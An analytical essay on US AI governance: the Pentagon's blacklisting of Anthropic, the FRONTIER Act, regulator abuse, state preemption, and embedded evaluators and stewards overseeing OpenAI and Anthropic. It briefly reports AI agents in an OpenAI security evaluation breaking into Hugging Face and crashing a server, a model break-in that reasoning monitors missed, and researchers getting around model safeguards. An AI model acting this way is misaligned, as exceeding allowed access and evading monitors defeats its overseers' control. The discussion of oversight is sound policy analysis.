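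Unless a court intervenes, Anthropic keeps part of what it won. Lin's judgment protects its business with civilian agencies and with companies whose work for Anthropic or use of Claude is unrelated to the military. But the Pentagon can keep Claude off its own systems, and its contractors can't use Claude on defence contracts. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported in August that the government would probably appeal against Lin's ruling.

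### The government's best argument

The Pentagon has a serious argument, though the insults on social media distract from it. An army needs equipment that works when soldiers use it, and AI is especially hard to be sure of. Government lawyers told Lin in July that models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot inspect them as it would a piece of hardware, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. Anthropic also trains Claude to balance helpfulness against values such as privacy and political freedom. That is good in a public chatbot, but an officer planning an urgent operation can't know in advance how the model will balance them.

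Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". He left it to the president and the defense secretary to weigh that danger against that of too few constraints. The argument extends to contractors, because removing Claude from the Pentagon's own computers does little good if the Pentagon then buys contractors' software with Claude built in.

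This is a strong reason to choose another supplier, and a reasonable one to keep Claude out of military products. It does not justify Trump's order to civilian agencies such as the Treasury, or Hegseth's boycott. It also applies to every large model. The government conceded to Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other company's "black box", so its only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

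Officials did not behave as if they feared sabotage, either. They planned to keep Claude on military systems for up to six months. Lin cites news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Mythos in April. Hegseth's distrust may have been genuine, but some officials, even in his own department, apparently did not share it.

Lin's injunction left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and switch to another supplier. The D.C. Circuit's ruling also lets the Pentagon exclude Anthropic from the work of Pentagon contractors. No court has ruled on whether the Pentagon may use AI for the surveillance that Anthropic refused to support.

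### Other suppliers accept

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the February posts. By June, Michael said, the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic. MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon was installing OpenAI and Google models across its classified networks, with minimal disruption according to Michael. It also reports that the Pentagon had told its offices and contractors to remove Anthropic's software by 29 September.

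Hegseth's January order required every AI contract to allow any lawful use, so OpenAI and Google presumably accepted that term. OpenAI's deal also reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff. He was not a neutral observer, because Anthropic had just lost the work to a rival. If the layer can make a model refuse to take part in mass surveillance, it could restrain the Pentagon more than Anthropic's clause did, which Anthropic could not enforce. If the Pentagon can switch the layer off, the only remaining limit is the law, which Amodei considers out of date.

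Some OpenAI and Google employees opposed the punishment and filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities. Their employers could have made Anthropic's refusal far more effective by insisting on the same two limits. The Pentagon would then have had to accept those limits, do without the best American models, or try to compel a supplier. But each company stood to gain if a competitor refused and it did not.

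The punishment made a joint refusal less likely. Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* cites a source in the contracting industry who said contractors feared the government could disqualify them for their past decisions or public stances. Lin's ruling will reassure some of them, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling will worry them again.

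Replacing Claude took months because a supplier has to fit its model into classified networks and can't just put it on a public cloud. Michael admitted that the Pentagon had depended on a single AI supplier, and said in May that it would "never again" do so. This dependence gave Anthropic most of its bargaining power. When the company used that power, it gave the Pentagon a good reason to prevent any supplier from having as much again.

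### What restrained the government?

Anthropic's refusal meant that the company itself would not knowingly help with mass surveillance or autonomous warfare, but there is little sign that the refusal prevented either. The dispute described in Lin's judgment is about contract wording, not a particular surveillance programme or weapon. The refusal made public a disagreement from private emails, but the Pentagon could change suppliers, so it did not have to ask Congress for new powers.

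Whether Anthropic could refuse depended partly on money. The contract was worth at most $100 million a year. The company told Lin that the full sanctions would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least twenty times as much. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with doubts or fears, and one partner switched to a rival's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. A start-up that sold mainly to the government might have given in before Lin issued the injunction. Government lawyers pointed out that Anthropic's revenue grew in the spring, but the injunction was protecting it by then.

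The Long-Term Benefit Trust does not appear in Lin's 59-page judgment. Amodei conducted the negotiations and announced the refusal at a time when the trust had chosen only three of the six directors. The trustees may have encouraged him privately, but no public evidence shows that he needed their encouragement. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation probably made the decision easier to defend to investors, since the company argued that giving up the two limits would erode its founding purpose.

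Many prominent people and groups filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, including 149 former judges, retired military commanders, Catholic theologians and the American Civil Liberties Union. Only one brief supported the government. The briefs did not persuade the court's majority, and they are weak evidence of what ordinary voters thought.

Anthropic's public criticism provoked the punishment, Lin found, but it also gave the company its strongest legal claim. If Anthropic had refused quietly and lost the contract, it could not have argued that it was punished for public criticism. Her judgment therefore protects a company that argues publicly with the government much better than one that only declines to serve it.

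Most of the restraint on the government came from the courts. Lin's injunction stopped the president's order within a month, and officials complied with the injunction while the case continued. Anthropic kept the access to customers that Trump and Hegseth had tried to take away. Congress had helped by writing section 3252 with limits and procedures that Lin could enforce.

This protection depended partly on Trump and Hegseth's carelessness. They announced the punishment before anyone had written a security assessment, and explained their motives to millions of people. Another administration could say nothing in public, cite only the contract term the company had rejected, and use the 2018 act. It would have a good chance of winning under the D.C. Circuit's ruling.

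## What stops regulators from misusing their power over AI companies?

A regulator that can inspect AI developers and stop their models could hurt a developer much more quietly than Trump and Hegseth did. If a chief executive published an essay attacking the president, an official could order one extra safety assessment after another. If the president had a friend at a rival company, the official could delay the developer's release for six weeks and cite biological risk. An agency that wanted help with surveillance could hint that its review would go faster if the developer dropped its objections.

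New York's Department of Financial Services, which will run the state's new AI office, has been accused of misusing its power. The National Rifle Association alleged that in 2018 Maria Vullo, then head of the department, told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would go easier on unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Six years later, in 2024, the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that such threats, if proved, would violate the First Amendment. In 2025 an appeals court found Vullo immune from damages.

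A regulator can also abuse its power by doing nothing, for example by ignoring a friendly developer's violations. A developer can sue if the regulator blocks its model, but courts will rarely order a regulator to act against violations it has ignored, and the public may never find out.

### The bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act for comment on 4 June 2026 as a discussion draft, without formally introducing it. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks and hire independent verification organizations. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), these verifiers would need a licence from the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is in the Commerce Department. Violations could cost a developer up to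 $1 million a day. The draft would also bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models.

Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the House GAAIA discussion draft called for audits twice a year, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an objection to the draft's "aggressive auditing regime". According to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, many observers expected the draft to die in committee.

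On 23 July the same six members who had released the draft introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending. It would have to hire an auditor every year to check that it follows its own framework, much as in Illinois, but the framework would also have to meet federal minimum requirements.

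A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also have to retain a licensed verifier at all times. The verifier would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months. It would judge whether, given the developer's precautions, a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard largely answers the objection that an auditor can only hold a company to its own vague promises. But there is no agreed way to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of a pandemic, so a verifier or an official could defend almost any answer.

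The bill's strongest power would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes two stages. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination that the model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", and lapses after 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close to wait. A final order requires a written finding and lapses after 90 days, though the secretary could renew it with a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

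A provisional order followed by a final one could therefore stop a model for 135 days without any renewal. A lead over rivals in this industry lasts a few months, so a stop of that length could do a company permanent commercial damage.

The bill has moved slowly. In August, Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to amend and vote on it in September. After the OpenAI incident, he also wanted to add rules on containing models. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still showed no action after the bill was referred to two committees. In mid-September, Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that no AI bill had reached the House floor. At the end of November, Dario Amodei was still writing about what a federal law should contain.

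### Amodei's outline

Amodei wants Congress to go further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law with at least five elements:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
- Embedded evaluators would work inside each developer.
- A "speed limit" would restrain recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, faster and faster.
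- The law would pace the frontier, meaning that it would slow the improvement of the most capable models so that safety work can keep up.

Under the speed limit, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei would also let the government block risky training, but he opposes a general pause.

The speed limit gives an official fairly little room for favouritism, because the waiting period would be the same for every company. Someone still has to decide which models count as much stronger, and a developer would want its new model to fall just short. Blocking a training run requires far more judgement, because the official has to predict what a model that does not exist yet will be able to do, and a judge has to review that prediction. The public would hardly notice if the official stopped a run for a bad reason, since no product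 would disappear from sale.

Embedded evaluators who worked for the government could also endanger a company. A government inspector with an employee's access to Anthropic in February 2026 might have read drafts of Amodei's refusal and the lawyers' advice on suing the Pentagon. Using evaluators from outside the government, with a duty to pass on only safety information, would reduce this risk.

In its June *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposed that an agency could act against a developer only on specific grounds. One is a violation, such as failing to publish a required report or using an evaluator that was unqualified or had too little access. The other is a finding, by the developer's own assessment or an outside evaluation, of a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could not act on its own view of the danger. Under one option, it would have to ask a court for every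 remedy, and temporary emergency measures would end after a set period unless the court upheld them.

| Proposal | Who decides | What they could stop | For how long | How a developer could fight it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, provisional order | Secretary of Commerce | Development, release or internal use of a model | 45 days | Expedited hearing, then federal courts in Washington |
| FRONTIER Act, final order | Secretary of Commerce, with a written finding | The same | 90 days, renewable on a fresh finding | The same |
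| Anthropic's June framework, court option | A court, at an agency's request | Release of further models; in extreme cases, use of released ones | Until the developer corrects the violation, or as long as the risk requires | By defending the lawsuit |

Anthropic would be subject to these rules and had recently been fighting the government in court, so it has obvious reasons to want a restrained regulator. Its proposed design would also make the agency rely heavily on the evaluator. If a lenient evaluator found no significant risk and the paperwork was in order, the agency could not act, even if its own scientists disagreed.

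### Is this regulatory capture?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The charge is that a leading company is asking for rules it can afford but its challengers cannot. Amodei wrote in the first *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic's support for regulation had already attracted this accusation.

People have good historical reason to be suspicious when a market leader asks for regulation. A small company has to spread the cost of lawyers, audits and delays over fewer sales. The leader also knows most about the technology, so it tends to have a large say in the standards. The FRONTIER Act requires developers to build "industry approaches" and "best practices" into their frameworks, and the current leaders will presumably have written many of those. A newcomer with a different and possibly safer method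 might struggle to show that it fits them.

The cost to small developers is a weaker complaint about these proposals. A company at the bottom of the FRONTIER Act's "large" tier would be spending an average of about $333 million a year on AI, and a $1 million audit would add 0.3% to that. Developers of any size with a model above the computing threshold would have to publish reports on their models and report serious incidents, but a company that can train such a model can probably manage the paperwork. Scott Franklin, one of the bill's Republican sponsors, says it covers only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*).

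Some of Amodei's requests would also be odd for a company seeking protection. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he does not want compliance with federal rules to protect developers from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes both passages in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and strongly agrees with them. The speed limit would also tend to restrict the company with the strongest model first, while its rivals caught up.

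Other evidence fits his argument less well. Anthropic's voluntary speed limit is 14 days, less than a quarter of the legal minimum he suggests, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, so investors apparently did not expect the plan to hurt it much, though one morning's trading in a volatile stock is weak evidence.

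Sacks and Karpf both distrust Amodei's motives but would respond in nearly opposite ways. Karpf thinks a race among a few unrestrained companies is likely to produce the worst outcomes, so he sees the danger of regulatory capture as a reason to keep the companies out of drafting the rules. It would be a reason to have no rules only if nobody else could write them.

### The case for voluntary testing

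The Trump administration has preferred to ask for cooperation. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary process in which developers can let federal agencies review new models for national security risks. The order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing before release, according to Mills' *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (2026). Two days after the signing, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

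There are specific arguments for making government testing voluntary and giving officials no power to block a model. Officials without that power cannot threaten to use it to get favours. Developers may share more with testers who cannot punish them. Federal agencies also know things about weapons and foreign hackers that no company does, so developers have a selfish reason to take part. And if the government's tests are bad, as early tests of a new technology often are, they do not delay any releases.

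But a careless developer can decline to take part, and the government can do little if a careful one takes part, fails the tests and releases the model anyway. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted the order to require tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

Voluntary testing also restrains officials less than it seems to. The government buys AI, approves mergers and controls exports, so a developer may feel unable to refuse a request to test its models. If officials then press it to change a model, they don't have to put their reasons in writing, and the developer has no order to appeal. A company can therefore be safer when officials have formal powers with clear limits than when they rely on informal pressure.

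### What each safeguard prevents, and what it costs

A narrow legal trigger makes it harder for an official to use a safety law in an unrelated dispute. The FRONTIER Act is narrow about the size of the harm, with almost the same threshold as the New York and Illinois laws, but it is much looser about timing. The bill defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material risk of such harm. Under a literal reading, a model that might plausibly help someone make a weapon in three years could pose an "imminent" risk today. A secretary looking for a pretext could use that reading to justify acting against a company. Congress could narrow the trigger by requiring evidence that the harm itself is close, or by listing the events that qualify, such as the theft of a model's weights.

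A narrow trigger may prevent a regulator from acting on a danger that the drafters did not foresee. Even under the FRONTIER Act, an official who wanted to halt OpenAI's agents in July 2026 would have had to connect a break-in at Hugging Face with mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

Written reasons make it harder for officials to invent a justification later. After the Pentagon designated Anthropic, government lawyers dropped one explanation of the danger and offered another. A judge who has the original reasons can hold the official to them. The FRONTIER Act requires the secretary to state the facts behind a final order, and Congress would receive every order, so opposition legislators would have something to investigate. However, the secretary must prepare a technical assessment only if the department has already published methods for making one, so a secretary who publishes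 no methods can skip it.

Writing out the reasons for an order takes time, and some reasons are dangerous to publish. An order that explained exactly how a model could help produce a virus would be useful to a terrorist. The secretary would have to put those details in a secret annex for the court and a few legislators, and everyone else would have to trust the people who had read it.

A quick appeal matters because an order can punish a company before a court rules on it. Lin took 27 days to suspend the measures against Anthropic. At that pace, a court would not act on a 45-day order until it was three-fifths over. If Anthropic takes in $17 billion a quarter, or about $185 million a day, losing a model that earns a tenth of its revenue for 45 days would cost it about $830 million.

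The FRONTIER Act gives companies some protection by putting the burden of justifying an order on the secretary at the first hearing, but the order stays in force unless someone suspends it or it lapses. Under Anthropic's court option, the government would lose an emergency restriction if it could not persuade a judge in time. This protects companies better, but a judge with little technical knowledge might have a few weeks to decide whether a model could kill thousands of people. If the judge wrongly lifts the restriction and the developer publishes the model's weights, nobody can recall them.

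All court challenges under the FRONTIER Act would go to the federal trial court in Washington, and then to the D.C. Circuit, which ruled for the Pentagon in September. Using one set of courts lets judges build expertise and avoids contradictory rulings like the two Anthropic received. But a developer could no longer bring its case in California, where Anthropic won.

Officials with fixed terms can refuse an improper order from the president without immediately losing their jobs. The FRONTIER Act does not provide this protection. The Secretary of Commerce serves at the president's pleasure and would appoint the Under Secretary for AI Security, who would write the rules and license the verifiers. The secretary would have to consult the under secretary before issuing an emergency order but would not need the under secretary's agreement. Fixed terms would also make a hostile or incompetent regulator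 harder to remove and would weaken voters' control. They may also be unlawful. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will, despite a statute that said otherwise.

Auditors outside the executive branch can make it harder for an official to invent a danger. If a verifier had approved a model's safeguards in May, a secretary who halted the model in June would need to explain what had changed. Under the FRONTIER Act, though, the under secretary could revoke a verifier's licence on listed grounds that include a finding that models the verifier approved were not safe enough. The bill requires verifiers to prove their independence from the AI industry but lists no similar test for independence from the government. A verifier that expected to lose its licence might find the problems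 the under secretary wanted it to find.

The under secretary could also order extra assessments of a very large developer at any time, for example to check earlier findings. This power is sensible after a serious incident, but the bill does not limit how often the under secretary may use it. Expert panels would advise on licences, and the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, would report on the verifiers every year. Congress could also ask that office to review whether the under secretary treats similar companies alike.

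Outside auditors add people who might leak secrets, and the FRONTIER Act would make them hard to hold responsible for bad work. A licensed verifier would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone showed by clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. Few firms might take the job without some protection, but this rule would mean that a verifier that was merely careless owed the victims nothing.

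Limits on compelled speech stop a regulator from using disclosure rules to make a company repeat the government's opinions. US courts generally let the government require businesses to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about their products, but they are more suspicious when the subject is contested. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The same principle could protect a developer from having to publish an official's view of its model's politics.

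It could also protect a developer that has something to hide. Whether the developer ran a test is a fact, but its assessment of how dangerous the model is looks more like an opinion, and a regulator needs that assessment most. A law would be safer from challenge if it required developers to report test results and internal decisions, and let the outside verifier assess the danger. Requiring confidential reports to a regulator would compel less public speech from the company, but the public would learn less.

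A government that finds one power too difficult to use may turn to another. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but officials could still act for other stated reasons, as the Pentagon did. Mills reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around their safeguards. The department can send such a letter to a single company without making a public rule, and Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary judicial review. The letter may have been justified, but a secretary who wanted to hurt a developer might well prefer that power to one that requires hearings, deadlines and reports to Congress.

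### One national rule or several?

Federal preemption of state AI laws would determine whether anyone else could step in when a federal regulator behaves badly. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes a growing patchwork of state laws, and supporters of the draft act argue that consistent national standards would be better for innovation. A developer trains one model for the whole country and cannot easily train a different version for each state. So far, however, a single rule would spare developers only a little work, because California, New York and Illinois have copied most of each other's rules on catastrophic risk.

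The June draft would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models but not laws about their use. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office said the draft would displace a California law requiring developers to summarise their training data, and would "federalize" the three states' frontier safety laws. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft turned a floor under state laws "into a federal ceiling". The ban would have expired after three years, so Congress would have had to defend it again to keep it.

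The FRONTIER Act's preemption covers fewer subjects. States could not impose new duties on developers concerning transparency, outside audits or incident reporting for catastrophic risk. They could still enforce general laws, protect children and regulate how people use AI. Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets, so it may displace existing laws despite the word "new". The office's summary gives no end date for the ban.

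If Congress passed the bill and a later under secretary lost interest in enforcing it, Illinois could not bring back its own audit. The under secretary could also raise the revenue and spending thresholds, in principle until a favoured developer fell below them, though the bill requires a public, risk-based rule and a 180-day delay.

State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue developers for breaking the federal law. But if the US attorney general sued over the same violations, a state could not start its own case and would have to pause one it had already begun. The state could resume its case only if the federal one ended without a binding decision on the merits. A US attorney general friendly to a developer might therefore be able to protect it by suing first and settling cheaply.

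Amodei wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states can add to. Anthropic's June framework is slightly more open to preemption of state law. It would allow narrow preemption only if Congress enacted rules at least as strong as the strongest in the framework, and states would keep authority over everything Congress had not specifically taken over. Either position would preserve some protection if a federal regulator failed to act.

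States are less help against a regulator that persecutes a company. A state cannot lift a federal order, and if every state could halt a model, a developer would have fifty more officials to fear. Some state attorneys general plan to run for governor and would welcome a fight with a famous technology company. It would make more sense to let several governments inspect a developer but only one stop it, subject to review by the courts. The extra inspections would cost money and expose more secrets, but if a federal official falsely accused a developer, a recent state audit could give its lawyers evidence that the official did not control.

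## How audits and stewardship structures can be combined

A company's stewards, like its lawyers, can use an audit. Trustees and foundation directors mostly work part time and learn about the company largely from its managers, so independent evidence would help them decide when to use their powers. By December 2026, a few links between outside reviewers and stewards existed. OpenAI's outside evaluators can take a complaint to the foundation's safety committee, and Anthropic's trustees can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. From 2028, Illinois auditors will have to assess developers' internal controls, which might lead them to ask what a company tells its stewards.

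### What two states can demand of OpenAI

OpenAI's foundation is a charity, so the attorneys general of Delaware and California could challenge the company's October 2025 restructuring. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's non-profits, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI first proposed to end the non-profit's oversight of the business, but it changed the plan under pressure from the two states, which then set conditions for not objecting to the new one.

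The most demanding condition is that, on safety and security, OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission, which is to make sure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not weigh the danger of releasing a risky model against the revenue it would bring, as directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could.

A lot depends on which decisions count as safety decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that had urged the states to block OpenAI's restructuring, points out that the company has not publicly explained how it decides this. Halting a model clearly counts, but OpenAI could treat cutting the budget of the team that monitors the model as an ordinary business decision.

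The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also sets out how the state can monitor OpenAI and its foundation. Senior people from OpenAI must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of one of the foundation's committees must be available twice a year. OpenAI must provide timely information about its operations before those meetings. The foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission, a weakening of its own rights or a move out of California. The state can hire experts to examine such a deal at the foundation's expense. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

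These powers are better suited to dealing with a corporate takeover than with an unsafe model. The agreement does not give the state the right to advance notice of a new model, to halt a model on its own authority, or to charge the foundation for an AI expert to examine one. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reports that both attorneys general reserved the right to go to court if OpenAI breaks the conditions. But a judge would want evidence of what the directors considered when they released the model, and a quarterly meeting whose agenda OpenAI helps set seems unlikely to provide it.

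Outsiders can see little of how the states have used these powers. When Not For Private Gain checked the commitments one by one in September 2026, there was no public information about how often the meetings took place or what anyone said at them. It had to presume that OpenAI was keeping several of its promises, for lack of evidence either way.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the OpenAI foundation's control "illusory" because the foundation had never visibly imposed its values on the business. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, has since testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee twice formally asked the company to delay a model. The committee's requests for more data delayed other models. Kolter said the company had not resisted. This partly answers Weissman, but a company has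 little reason to resist a delay that does it little harm, and nobody has said which models the committee delayed or for how long.

In the Hugging Face incident, according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a security evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later. Nobody outside the company knows whether it told the safety committee about any of this at the time. The committee is made up of part-time board members, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that it had staff of its own.

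The states had also required that a second director, in addition to Kolter, sit only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano's appointment in September appears to have met that condition about a month before the deadline.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. He wanted them to check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and the finished models. Sam Altman promised evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI too. Both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

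Early access matters because the Hugging Face incident began well before the models were finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this point. Apollo had an interest in the conclusion, since it is a testing organisation that wanted to do the work, but the dates support it.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that six METR staff have desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues on that team.

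Anthropic does not pay METR, which also refuses donations from AI companies and their employees. METR can afford this because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. Anthropic also uses SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors: METR, Apollo, Transluce (a non-profit research laboratory) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models). METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. A comparison of three teams shows that their terms vary.

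| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people; first study lasted eleven weeks | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| What they may see | About as much as Anthropic's risk team | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved employees | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected tests and transcripts |
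| What the company can keep out of print | Certain kinds of sensitive information | Confidential information, and employees' remarks that nobody has confirmed | Non-public information, and all results about internal-only models |
| Can the company veto the report? | No | No general veto announced | No general veto announced |

The table's first column is closest to what the two chief executives promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. She noticed that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal chat and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects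 to deepen its relationships with the assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge, which seems right.

The rule about employees' remarks is the most awkward. If an engineer told Apollo that someone had switched off a safety monitor for a month, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo proved it independently. OpenAI has a fair reason for the rule, since engineers can be wrong, but the rule also gives the company some control over the evidence it would least like published. Apollo may at least say that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential.

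Goodfire's role is closer to a consultant's, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

None of these evaluators is as secure in its position as a bank examiner. OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team in advance and decides whether to grant requests for more access. The arrangements at both companies are voluntary, so either company could presumably end its own or not renew it. The public would notice if METR suddenly left Anthropic, which gives METR some protection. It might not notice if Transluce's six-week pilot led to no further assessment, although Transluce and OpenAI say they intend to follow it with a fuller one in early 2027.

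The best feature of OpenAI's programme is its connection to the stewards. Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions directly to the foundation's safety committee, which will also receive the complete findings. This matters most for models that OpenAI uses only internally, because Transluce may not publish anything about them. The committee's members might then be the only people outside management who know of a serious problem and have the power to stop the model.

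Anthropic connects audits to its stewardship structure less firmly. Its scaling policy provides for outside review of its risk reports in some circumstances, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review at other times. Mowshowitz noted that the Trust did not ask for one of the August report, but METR reviewed parts of it anyway. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, and for the November one it gave METR a private version of the report and extensive other data. A standing right to see METR's complete findings would help the trustees more than the power to request a review, which they have to remember to use.

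### When both checks miss the same thing

How many additional breaches stewards catch depends on whether they miss the same ones as the auditor. In an invented example, developers commit 100 serious breaches of their safety rules, of which an auditor catches 60 and a board of stewards catches 50. If the two fail independently, the stewards catch half of the 40 breaches that the auditor missed, and 20 go undetected. But if the stewards miss every breach that the auditor missed, all 40 go undetected.

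If the auditor misses 40 of 100 breaches, the number that escape both checks is 40 multiplied by the stewards' chance of missing those same cases. That is 40 × 0.5 = 20 if the stewards miss half of all breaches independently of the auditor, and 40 × 1 = 40 if they miss every breach the auditor misses. If the stewards added nothing, the auditor would have to catch 80 breaches instead of 60 to bring the number down to 20. Giving the stewards a different source of information may well be easier. Fewer than 20 could escape if the stewards concentrated on what auditors see least, such as how the chief executive treats people who bring bad news.

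A breach that is caught will continue unless someone acts on it. If independent checks find 80 of the original 100 breaches but the stewards act on only half of those, 60 continue. If two overlapping checks found only 60 but all of those were stopped, 40 would continue. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly warns that evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions.

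Several features of the current arrangements could make the two checks fail together:

- **Shared information.** Auditors and stewards both rely heavily on the company's records. If a log is false, stewards who read only the auditor's summary of it will be no wiser than the auditor.
- **Shared tools.** An auditor and a committee that both relied on monitors of a model's written reasoning would both have missed the Mythos 5 break-in.
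- **Shared dependence on the company.** METR depends on developers for access, and OpenAI's foundation depends on the business for its wealth, so each has something to lose by deciding that a valuable model is dangerous.
- **One appointing circle.** METR, which evaluates both companies, grew out of a research centre that Christiano founded. He has been a steward at both.

The last of these is not a sign of misconduct, and people in this circle understand the risks much better than most. But colleagues who have worked together for years may worry about the same dangers and trust the same tests. A steward who had spent a career investigating industrial accidents would know less about AI but might ask a question none of them had thought of.

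### A developer ignores its own framework

In an invented case, staff at a company with OpenAI's structure test a new model and find that it has crossed a threshold at which the company should hold it back under its own framework. The chief executive still wants to use it inside the company to speed up research.

| Who knows | What they can do | What happens if they do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The staff who ran the test | Object, or report the breach inside the company or to the state | The model goes into use, and nobody else may hear of it |
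| Embedded evaluators, if the model falls within their assessment | Go to executives or directly to the safety committee | The committee hears only what management tells it |
| The safety committee, if someone tells it | Order safeguards or halt the model | The model stays in use unless the foundation's full board steps in |
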